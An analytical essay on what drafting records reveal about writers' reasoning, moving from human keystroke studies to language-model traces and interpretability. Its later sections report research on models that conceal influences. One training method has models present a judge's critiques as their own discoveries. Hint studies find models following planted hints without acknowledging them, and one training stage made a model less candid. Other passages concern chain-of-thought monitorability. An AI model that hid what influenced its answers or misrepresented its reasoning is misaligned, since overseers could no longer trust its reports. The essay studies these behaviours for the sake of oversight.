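In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled intentions over a much longer period. They recorded ten graduate students writing five computer science papers over four months and gave each of the 61,504 recorded actions one of 15 labels. The most common labels were text production (57.4%), clarity (11.5%) and idea generation (7.0%).

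On a sample of 1,000 keystrokes, the annotators reached a weighted F1 score of 0.71. F1 combines the share of one annotator's uses of a label that match the other's with the share of the other's uses that the first annotator also found. An annotator who labeled everything text production would score only about 0.42 against a colleague whose labels followed the overall proportions. But weighting makes the common labels count for more, so agreement on the rarer labels could still be poor.

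Some examples in *ScholaWrite* are open to question. Le and colleagues illustrate the label "scientific accuracy" with a correlation that an author changed from 0.78 to 0.68. The author may have rerun the analysis, but may also have corrected a typo, since 6 and 7 are next to each other on the keyboard. Replacing "We believe" with "We posit" is labeled as linguistic style, although an author might do it to present a personal opinion as a premise. The scheme allows only one primary intention per edit, so if the author had both aims, the label leaves one out.

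Before labelling an edit, an annotator has to decide where it begins and ends. A single keystroke is usually too small to have a purpose, and *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* (2023) warns that keystroke logs can be too fine-grained to use alone. Comparing drafts can also split one change into several. Tian, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units*, give the example of a writer who changes "in a week" to "in a few weeks". Software may report this as two operations, inserting "few" and replacing "week", though the writer made one change to the length of time.

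Tian and colleagues collected 113 student essays in two drafts. For each of 4,344 pairs of neighbouring operations, two experts separately decided whether both operations served the same purpose. They agreed 94.28% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.85.

That is impressive, but the experts had an easier question to answer than Conijn and colleagues' coders did. Two people can agree that "few" and "weeks" belong together without agreeing on why the writer wanted a longer interval. The students had also received feedback from an AI system before they revised, so a comment may have prompted an edit that looks spontaneous to anyone who has only the drafts.

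Tian and colleagues then gave the same task to language models, and most did worse than a simple rule that merges neighbouring operations when no unchanged text separates them. The rule scored 0.825 on macro-F1, which averages the scores for pairs that belong together and pairs that don't. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given instructions and in some tests a few worked examples, scored 0.575 at best.

Much of the gap came from the experts' convention that unchanged text could sit in the middle of a revision but never begin or end one. When Tian and colleagues mechanically corrected GPT-5.5's answers to fit this convention, its best score rose to 0.808. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that they trained on the experts' decisions did best, at 0.859. Doing well on this task therefore depends heavily on knowing the experts' rules, as well as understanding what the student was trying to do.

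### Whether agreement makes a label true

Coders may agree often because their labels are right or because they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a log contains 100 edits that look like corrections of tense, but ten had some other cause. Two coders who label all 100 as grammar corrections will agree every time and be wrong ten times. They would agree just as often if 50 of the edits had another cause. Coders who had only the log of the "eager learner" clause might well agree on "grammar" in this way.

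Agreement does put an upper limit on accuracy. If only one label can be true of an edit, and two coders choose different labels, at most one of them is right. So if they agree on a proportion $A$ of the edits, their average accuracy can be no higher than

$$A + \frac{1 - A}{2} = \frac{1 + A}{2}$$

Agreement of 94.28% therefore allows an average accuracy of up to about 97%. It sets no useful lower limit, because the coders could both be wrong about every edit on which they agree. Low agreement is more informative, because when coders can't agree on the purpose of a change in meaning, either many of their labels are wrong or the categories overlap.

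Researchers can also raise agreement without learning anything new about the writer. Le and colleagues settled disagreements through several rounds of discussion with a cognitive linguist, who refined the definitions of the labels. This is good practice, but it makes labels more consistent whether or not they interpret the writer correctly. A fixed rule like the one in *IRIS* is the extreme case, since a computer that applies it twice to the same log will produce the same result both times.

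One partial test of the labels is whether they fit other evidence. Earlier research found that people correct spelling and grammar more often when they write in a second language. In Conijn and colleagues' data, second-language students did not make more typing corrections or more language corrections than native speakers. The team points out that the sample may have been too small and that the groups differed from those in the earlier research. The labels may also be faulty, which the agreement figures can't rule out. Ruling it out would take evidence from outside the log, such as the writer's own account, or an experiment in which the researcher plants an error and so knows what triggered the correction.

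### Stated reasons in a model's revision history

When a model generates "Wait, that date is wrong" before a correction, or an agent comments on a file edit, the reader doesn't have to infer the purpose from the edit itself. But the stated reason is also generated by the model, and may not be the actual one.

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method from Alibaba, motivated by the observation that reasoning helps models much more with mathematics than with writing. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 73.9 on a mathematics competition, while the version without reasoning scored 24.6. On WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, they scored 79.1 and 78.2. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the patterns in the reasoning traces. It found a great deal of planning in the writing traces but very little checking or backtracking, which were both common in the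 mathematics traces.

Liu and colleagues tried to add the missing patterns. One model writes a draft, and a second model, the judge, scores it and describes its faults. The first model then rewrites the judge's comments as its own train of thought. The team suggests phrases such as "Wait, I notice that..." and instructs the model to present every discovery as its own insight, without mentioning outside feedback. They kept the revisions that raised the judge's score and turned them into 3,000 training examples.

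In those examples, the stated trigger is false, because the writer appears to notice a fault that the judge pointed out. The fault may be real, and the revision did earn a higher score, so the trace's justification for the change can be correct even though its account of the cause is not. A small Qwen model also scored higher on WritingBench after training on the full traces (80.7) than after training on the final answers alone (76.7).

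Once trained, the model works without a judge. When a user asked for a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary week, the model generated "Wait, I notice a critical time overlap" midway through its trace. A celebrity event from 14:00 to 16:00 clashed with a light show from noon to 20:00, and the model moved the light show to the evening. The model may well have detected the clash, since no judge supplied the comment. But the phrase is weak evidence that it did, because the model learned it from examples in which the writer had noticed nothing. The clash itself is better evidence, because a reader can check the timetable.

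Liu and colleagues also classified the trained model's revisions by purpose. The figures give each purpose's share of the revisions on WritingBench and on DeepResearch Gym, which asks for research reports:

| Purpose of revision | WritingBench | DeepResearch Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the user's requirements | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| Correcting facts or logic | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| Improving quality in other ways | 69.6% | 41.1% |

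This is not a breakdown of the model's reasons. DeepSeek-V3.1, another language model, assigned the labels after reading the traces. It counted only revisions that it judged to have improved the text, and the team looked only at tasks on which the trained model had beaten a comparison model, so pointless revisions are missing. Whether a revision improved the answer is also a causal question, which experiments that alter the trace can answer better than a labeller. The largest category includes every improvement that doesn't correct an error or meet a stated requirement, so it reveals very little about why the model made the change.

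Liu and colleagues give no agreement figure for these labels. They asked three experts to review 100 answers that models had scored for quality, and the experts accepted about 90% of the evaluations. That supports the scoring but doesn't test the purpose labels. The experts also saw each score and the reasoning behind it before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had scored the answers themselves.

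A model's records can reveal more about what triggered a revision than a keystroke log can. A person may revise because of an instruction they remember or a remark they overheard, and a keystroke log won't contain either. Apart from what a model learned in training, anything that prompts it to revise has to be in its context, and a developer can save the whole context. Someone with the complete records from Liu and colleagues' project could find the judge's list of faults in the model's instructions, just before the model claimed to have noticed them, but someone with only the finished trace would not know there had been a judge.

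## Thinking that leaves no trace in the draft

The third premise is that little of importance went unrecorded. For the "This was" log, that means the writer did not silently try and reject another wording, though writers often do. In his 1987 article *Pre-text and Composing*, Stephen Witte gave the name "pre-text" to wording that a writer tries out in the mind, holds in memory and sometimes alters before writing any of it down.

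Suppose a scientist has to report a disappointing result. She thinks of "The experiment failed", but that sounds as though the equipment broke. She considers "The experiment found nothing", worries that a reviewer will object, and then types "The experiment was inconclusive" without a typing mistake. She has changed her claim twice, but the keystroke log contains only a pause and four words. If she had typed out each version, a coder would have counted two changes of meaning.

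The advanced learner did something similar when she built up "by taking advantage of whatever favourable aspects it may offer to you" from a plain Spanish clause. Researchers know about the intermediate versions only because she was thinking aloud. Even thinking aloud may not capture everything that precedes a sentence. *Planning Aids for Writers*, citing Witte among others, notes that writers may have to turn an abstract or even non-verbal representation of meaning into language.

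### Planning the next sentence while typing this one

Writers also think while they type. Torrance and Conijn describe composition as a cascade, in which the writer prepares the coming words while still typing the current ones. They cite a reanalysis by Roeser and Torrance of keystroke data from adolescents who wrote short argumentative essays. Using a mixture model, Roeser and Torrance found that the writers paused for an average of about 430 milliseconds before more than half of their sentences, and only about 1.2 seconds before the rest.

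430 milliseconds is about as long as young adults take between keys when fluently copying meaningless strings such as "tjxgfl". A writer could hardly choose a point, find the words and arrange the grammar in that time. Torrance and Conijn conclude that the writers had partly planned the next sentence while finishing the previous one. A quick start could also come from a writer who types "However" with only a rough idea of what comes next and works out the rest while typing. In both cases the planning happens during typing, so someone looking for pauses would miss it.

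Hall and colleagues' university students paused for longer between sentences, but even their slower group of pauses averaged only 5.53 seconds. That is less than the roughly ten seconds that Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, gave in 1992 as the minimum for what he called the "intendedly rational band" of mental activity. He distinguished this from a "cognitive band" of operations that take around one second. Deciding whether to concede an objection would usually belong to the slower band, while retrieving a spelling or the name of an everyday object belongs to the faster one. Torrance and Conijn stress that the fast operations serve the writer's goals, but that the writer can't control them or observe them by introspection.

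The scientist could have told an interviewer about the sentence "The experiment failed" because she considered and rejected it. She could not have explained how the word "inconclusive" came to mind. A think-aloud protocol might therefore recover her pre-text, but not the fast processing that supplied the words.

Short pauses and a clean first draft don't prove that a writer never deliberated, since the deliberation may have happened earlier. Two people might each type "We regret any inconvenience this may have caused". One works in customer service and types it forty times a week. The other is a lawyer who spent the morning deciding whether the company should admit fault. Their logs could be identical even though the lawyer put far more thought into the sentence.

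### Rhymes prepared before the line

A language model can also compute something about a later word before it generates the words in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

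To check, the researchers had to interpret the model's activations, which have no obvious meaning on their own. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model's calculations using 30 million components called features. Each feature is active on only a narrow range of text. Researchers can read the passages that activate a feature and label it, for example as "rabbit".

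The team then traced "rabbit", the last word of the couplet, back to the features that had contributed to it. Important features were active at the line break, before the model had generated any of the second line. The end of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which in turn activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

The transcoder only approximates the model, so the team tested the hypothesis from this tracing by altering Claude's own activations. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model could end the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also found that the "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like" in the original line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In another test, suppressing both candidates and activating a feature for "green"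 changed the final word only when done at the line break.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 25 other poems by activating "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" activated, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line leads naturally to "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light", so the altered plan seems to have outweighed the requirement to rhyme.

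This partly resembles pre-text, since two endings were candidates and only one was written. But the team found features for individual words, not a complete line that the model composed and then altered internally. They also found these features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

### Later tests on open models

Other researchers could not check the result directly because neither Claude nor the transcoder was public, so they turned to models whose weights anyone can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a much simpler method on 23 such models. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. This steered the second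 line towards the other rhyme in most of the models, including some with only a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and the model normally followed it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead. They also removed the first line and the final word from ordinary couplets and asked each model to complete what was left. Each model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line already favored that rhyme.

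*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes that word to appear and also shapes the words before it. The paper's clearest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should end with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it generates the noun. Among the Qwen3 models the researchers examined, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. When the researchers switched off the features for "accountant", the model became less likely to choose "an".

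The noun had influenced the model's choice of "an", though someone reading the output from left to right might suppose that the model wrote "an" and then chose a noun to follow it. The order of words in a drafting history may differ from the order in which the model, or a person, settled on them.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time, but the models did not seem to adjust the words leading up to it. To test this, they removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one generated with steering and one without, and had a steered model complete each. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases. The Qwen3 models tended to retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line as they neared the end of the second, rather than planning the whole line.

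This may also explain some of Maar and colleagues' results. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line could change the information the model later retrieves from that word, without any plan in between. It wouldn't explain why the intermediate words changed in a way that suited the new rhyme, and the two teams disagree on this point.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran the closest equivalent of the original experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Activating a feature for a new rhyme had almost all of its effect at the last token before the rhyming word. When Jacopin activated a word at the line break, it usually became the first word of the new line, and the rhyme stayed the same. Because the available transcoders might not capture a plan, Jacopin also ran a test without them, copying all of the activations at the line break from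 a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying.

Jacopin says this limits the original finding but doesn't refute it, which seems right. The models were tiny, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. Today's leading models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku and may plan further ahead, but none of these experiments measured that. The experiments do show that some models prepare a word before generating the text that leads to it, and that a reader who has only the text can't tell when this has happened.

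A model's own account may not help either. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. Like the scientist who came up with the word "inconclusive", the model had no access to the process that produced its answer.

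### Hints that models use but do not mention

A reasoning trace can also leave out something that would have been easy to put into words. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a model used a hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they used six types of hint with questions from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain these models' omissions.

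Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, and then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. One type of hint only reordered the options, so there was no added text to mention. The results for the other five were:

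| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers whose trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that influenced their answers, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged hints that suggested cheating most often, and appeals to authority or to their own consistency least often. This may be because a stolen answer key seems more worth mentioning than a professor's opinion.

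These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher defines an acknowledgement. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4's judgements. Young's other method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues', and Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement may all have contributed to the difference. Some answers may have switched by chance, since each model answered the version without a hint only once.

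Readers who see only the final answer miss more. Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the models were prompted to select one option, and a short answer would normally leave out most of the reasoning.

The share of hints that a model acknowledges also doesn't tell a reader how often its traces will mislead, because some models follow hints more than others. The proportion of hinted questions with an unacknowledged influence is

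$$U = F(1 - A)$$

where $F$ is how often the model follows a hint and $A$ is how often it acknowledges a hint it followed. If one model follows 10% of hints and acknowledges a quarter of those, $U$ is 7.5%. If another follows 40% and acknowledges three-quarters, $U$ is 10%, so the more candid model produces more misleading traces.

### Influences that arrive through tools

Agents read emails, files and search results as well as instructions, and any of these may affect what they write. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also received evidence of the user's political views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. The evidence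 was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views.

Gema and colleagues counted a trace as disclosing the influence of the user's views only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15 models disclosed this less often when the evidence of those views came through a tool than when the same text came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the views.

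Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence. The team reduced this risk by including only scenarios in which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence. They also tested whether 11 of the models could identify the user's preference from the material alone, and each did so more than 80% of the time. Misunderstanding the emails therefore probably doesn't explain most of the cases in which the models didn't mention the preference.

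For someone reading an agent's revision history, these results are more worrying than the quiz questions. If an agent softens a paragraph after opening the user's inbox, the log will probably record that it opened the inbox, but the trace may not show that the emails influenced the change.

### Computation and disclosure

Computation that a model never puts into words differs from an influence that it could have stated but did not. Claude's estimate of the rough size of 36 + 59 was unwritten computation. The estimate was not in the prompt, and Claude described a different method when asked. A professor's opinion in the prompt is an influence the model could state, since it can read the opinion and often refers to it.

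*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) gives one reason to think that models could disclose more than they do. The researchers tested OLMo-3, whose developer has published versions from several stages of training. After it had learned to imitate worked examples, the model often derived the correct answer, noticed that this conflicted with the hint it had been given, and wrote that it was giving in. After a later stage, which trained it to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, it followed hints less often but was less open when it did. It tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that answer as its own insight. The researchers caution that this one family of models may not be typical.

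The main experiment by Dhoot and colleagues tested how far models can use a hint without writing anything about it. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, science questions that each model could already answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. A complex hint gave a calculation whose result identified the wrong answer. As Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. It may therefore need to write out the steps of the complex hint to use it.

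All 11 models chose an answer more often when a simple hint pointed to it, and they often did not mention the hint. GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without acknowledging them at a rate 38 percentage points higher than the rate at which it chose the same wrong answers without a hint. With complex hints, the difference fell to 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always disclosed them.

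This is encouraging for anyone hoping to catch a model doing something complicated, but the experiment leaves the reason uncertain. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't solve it without writing, or because writing out the calculation makes it less likely to use the result. Models also differ in when they need to write. Most of the models had to write out their working to multiply large numbers reliably, but Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without it.

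Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out calculations they could have done silently. These extra steps make the trace more useful to a reader but less dependable, because a model that writes them out only by habit could stop after further training, and its answers might be no worse.

The two omissions require different evidence. To find an unmentioned hint, a developer can remove the suspected passage from the model's context and ask the question again. Finding unwritten computation requires access to the activations, and even then researchers may not find it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied answers that changed after a model read an authority's opinion. On a small set of cases, another model correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule that used only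 the final answers did just as well. The researchers also analyzed the activations in seven ways and could not isolate a compact mechanism that produced the change.

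## When writing the draft is part of the thinking

Much of a writer's thinking never reaches the page, but some of it may happen only because the writer is writing. If people work out what they think by writing it down, a drafting history contains part of their reasoning. That would support the fourth premise, that the recorded steps helped produce the result.

Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, describe a student who seems to have worked this way while writing an article about whether dependence on the internet is a good thing. After listing good and bad effects, she asked in the text whether people should ban the internet, answered no, and wrote that moderation is what matters. She then recalled an alcohol industry slogan about drinking in moderation, tried the idea out on health insurers and online games, and arrived at "enjoy the internet but in moderation". She pasted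 the phrase in as her title, deleted the paragraphs that had led to it, and wrote a short conclusion. A reader of the finished article would see her conclusion but would need the keystroke log, which preserves the deleted paragraphs, to see how she reached it.

### Two accounts of where new ideas come from

In 1987, the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of writing. In knowledge-telling, which they considered typical of novices, writers put down what they remember in roughly the order it comes to mind. In knowledge-transforming, writers test their ideas against what the text has to achieve, and the ideas change as a result. Suppose a student is writing an article arguing that her town should close its high street to cars. In knowledge-telling, she writes about pollution, then noise, then a friend's accident. In knowledge-transforming, she remembers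 that shopkeepers will read the article, wonders how they would receive deliveries, and ends up favouring a ban only at weekends.

Flower and Hayes also thought that writers make discoveries by solving problems of this kind. They saw forming sentences as mostly putting existing ideas into words.

In his dual-process theory, David Galbraith accepts that writers learn by reorganising their ideas for a reader, but adds that forming a sentence can create an idea that wasn't in any plan. He argues that much of what people know is stored in the strengths of connections among many simple units, as in an artificial neural network, rather than as ready-made statements, so a writer has to assemble a statement each time. One sentence captures only part of what the writer knows. Once written, it feeds back into the network and prompts another that may qualify or contradict it. Galbraith calls this process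 knowledge-constituting.

Galbraith and Baaijen illustrate this with an invented student who is explaining why a balance beam tips. The student writes that more weight on one side makes the beam tip that way, then adds "if the weight is placed at the same location". The student hadn't planned to discuss distance, but adding this condition leads them to think that a weight nearer the centre might not tip the beam, and then to suggest that both weight and distance matter.

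The theory also implies that a writer who follows each thought may produce a muddled text, but that keeping strictly to an outline may shut out new thoughts.

### Baaijen and Galbraith's experiment

The two accounts make different predictions about keystroke logs. If discovery comes from deliberate problem-solving, the students who learn most should plan each sentence carefully. If Galbraith is right, they should start sentences quickly and correct them as they go, provided they aren't following an outline. Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, tested these predictions with 84 students at the University of Groningen and analysed data from 78 of them.

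Each student spent ten minutes listing ideas about whether society's growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good development. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to spend five minutes writing either a structured outline or a single sentence summing up their opinion. Both groups then had half an hour to write an article for the university newspaper, with their plans beside them. Just before and just after writing, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they knew about the topic. Two writing tutors graded the articles on a nine-point scale.

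Baaijen and Galbraith combined eleven measures from the logs into two scales. The first measured how spontaneous or controlled each student's sentence production was. Spontaneous writers paused briefly before a sentence, typed in short bursts and made many corrections at the point where they were adding text, while controlled writers paused for longer and then typed longer, cleaner bursts. (A later summary by Hall and colleagues describes the controlled writers' bursts as short, which doesn't match the original paper.) The second scale measured how linear the writing was, meaning whether a student wrote from top to bottom or kept moving around to insert, revise and reorder text.

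Among students who had written a one-sentence plan, the more spontaneous writers reported larger gains in understanding. Gains were generally small among students who had made an outline, and the more spontaneous writers in that group reported smaller ones. Students who wrote less linearly also tended to report larger gains, but this correlation was weak (0.24) and no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the quality of the articles.

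Across all the students, linearity had no significant correlation with the quality of the articles, although Hall and colleagues, who include both Baaijen and Galbraith, summarise the experiment as linking non-linear writing to better texts as well as greater understanding. Controlled sentence production, with its longer pauses, was associated with better articles only among students who had a one-sentence plan and also wrote non-linearly. Someone who saw a student jumping around the document would need to know about the student's plan and how they produced sentences before expecting a good article.

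These results fit Galbraith's theory better than the older account, particularly because spontaneous writing was associated with greater understanding but not with better texts. But the researchers assigned only the type of plan, and the students chose how to write, so some may have started their sentences faster because they were already having new ideas. Galbraith and Baaijen also concede that problem-solving might explain the findings if writers solve small problems within sentences and larger ones across the whole text. Five years later, in *Estimating the effects of writing beliefs, writing processes and drafting strategies*, Hall (2023) still counted only two published studies that had tested the theory's account of how writers develop their understanding.

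A single self-rating is also an uncertain measure of learning. Peters (2025), in *Cognitive Processes in Writing-to-Learn*, asked 78 students to read a passage about solar activity, plan with an outline or one sentence, and write about it from memory. With either kind of plan, students rated their own knowledge lower after writing. Peters suggests that writing had shown them what they didn't know. In another of Peters's experiments, 116 people either wrote about a passage or only thought about what they would write. Two days later, those who had written did better on short-answer questions, even though their self-ratings had fallen more.

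The falling ratings don't contradict the earlier experiment, because Peters's participants were recalling a text they had just read rather than working out an opinion. The short-answer scores support the broader claim that writing does something silent thought doesn't, but they also show that a writer can learn from a draft and feel less knowledgeable afterward.

### The same log after different plans

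The researchers would have missed the link between sentence production and understanding, like the one between pausing and quality, if they had not manipulated planning. Each step towards controlled sentence production went with a fall of 0.19 in their measure of gained understanding when students had written a one-sentence plan, but a rise of 0.14 when they had written an outline. In a class split equally between the two kinds of plan, the slopes would average out to about −0.03, and a researcher would probably conclude that it made no difference how students produced their sentences.

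Suppose two students leave nearly identical logs, with quick starts and constant small corrections. One may be finding out what she thinks, while the other may be hastily turning an outline into prose. A log of the article alone can't distinguish them, because the difference is in what they did in the five minutes before starting it. An agent's file edits are ambiguous in the same way if the reader doesn't know whether the agent's instructions already contained a detailed plan.

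### Why a model may have to write things down

The case for reading a language model's drafts rests on how the model is built. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the results of the layers below it, for the current token and earlier ones. A result from the top of the stack can't return to the bottom until the model has turned it into a token and read it back. If a problem needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the stack allows, the model has to write some of those steps down.

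Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by counting only steps that must happen one after another. For example, a group can add eight numbers in three rounds: four people each add a pair, two people add the four results in pairs, and one person adds the last two. Extra people can't reduce the number of rounds if each addition combines only two numbers. Opaque serial depth is similarly the length of the longest chain of basic operations that a model can perform without passing through something a person can read.

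For a tiny network with one input, two middle layers of four units each and one output, the calculation goes like this:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a number and applies a simple function, which takes 2 rounds.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values (1 round), adds them in pairs (2 rounds) and applies the function (1 round), which takes 4.
- The output multiplies four values and adds them, which takes 3.

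The depth is therefore at most 9. By the same method, the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20. Writing adds far more, because each new token allows another pass through the whole stack. With a thousand tokens of reasoning, the limit on the full chain rises to more than 11 million.

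These figures set an upper limit on what a model could do without writing, but they don't measure what it does. In eleven thousand rounds, a model could do a good deal of unwritten work, including preparing a rhyme before it writes the line that leads to it. It can also do many calculations in parallel within each round. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, can't be solved in few rounds, no matter how many calculations run in parallel. But nobody has shown that choosing the main argument of an essay is such a problem, so the necessity argument is stronger for a long calculation than for most decisions about a text.

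It also depends on the model's design. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the measure and gave an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the number of values that represent each token inside the model, $S$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With $L = 60$, $d = 8{,}192$ and $S = 131{,}072$, the depth is 5,160. Making the text eight times as long raises the depth only to 5,340, but running the same 60 layers twice per token doubles it to 10,320. If a model passed its activations back to itself in place of words, the depth would grow with every step of reasoning.

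Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly among openly released models that reason in text, and none of these models exceeds 17,000 on their measure. Readers can't check the depth of models whose designs are secret. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that Astra's reasoning traces were substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. Some reports suggest that Astra reuses its layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider it unclear why the traces became less useful, but think greater depth may have contributed.

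All of these calculations assume that a person can read the written text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging this by whether people can use the text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by whether training pushed the text to resemble human writing. Sheffield and colleagues use a version of the second test so that anyone can calculate a model's depth before training begins. They therefore count a text as readable even if later training has garbled it. A low depth means that long reasoning must pass through the text, but people may still be unable to follow it.

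### Correct answers with invalid traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a useful trace is also valid. It used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems that resemble school mathematics. In one, a salt marsh contains manatees, each manatee has certain organs, and the question is how many organs the marsh contains. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities each step should use, so it can check a model's trace automatically.

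In a valid trace for this problem, the model finds 21 manatees, 21 salivary glands per manatee and 18 of another organ, the ileum. It then adds the numbers of glands and ilea, 21 and 18, to get 16, because iGSM arithmetic starts again from zero at 23, as a clock does at 12. If the model added the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, the answer would still be right, because both numbers are 21, but the step would make no sense and the checker would reject the trace.

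The team trained small models from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, giving them only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They tested the models on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any in training. For comparison, they trained another model to give answers without a trace.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
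| Correct answers, trained with valid traces | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers, trained without traces | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Share of the first model's correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of those invalid traces with no error visible in the trace itself | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

The first two rows support the necessity argument. Without written steps, the model scored little better on the harder problems than the roughly 15% it would have gotten by always answering zero. But as the problems grew, a correct answer became weaker evidence that the trace was valid. At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had invalid traces. Just under half of those were visibly faulty, mostly because they didn't follow the required format. The other 384 had consistent names and correct arithmetic, so a reader could find the error only by comparing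 them with the problem.

Luck explains some of this, since there are only 23 possible answers and zero is common. At the hardest level, the model gave a wrong answer, an invalid trace, or both on 2,470 problems. It answered 750 of these correctly, or about 30%. That is twice the score for always answering zero, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation.

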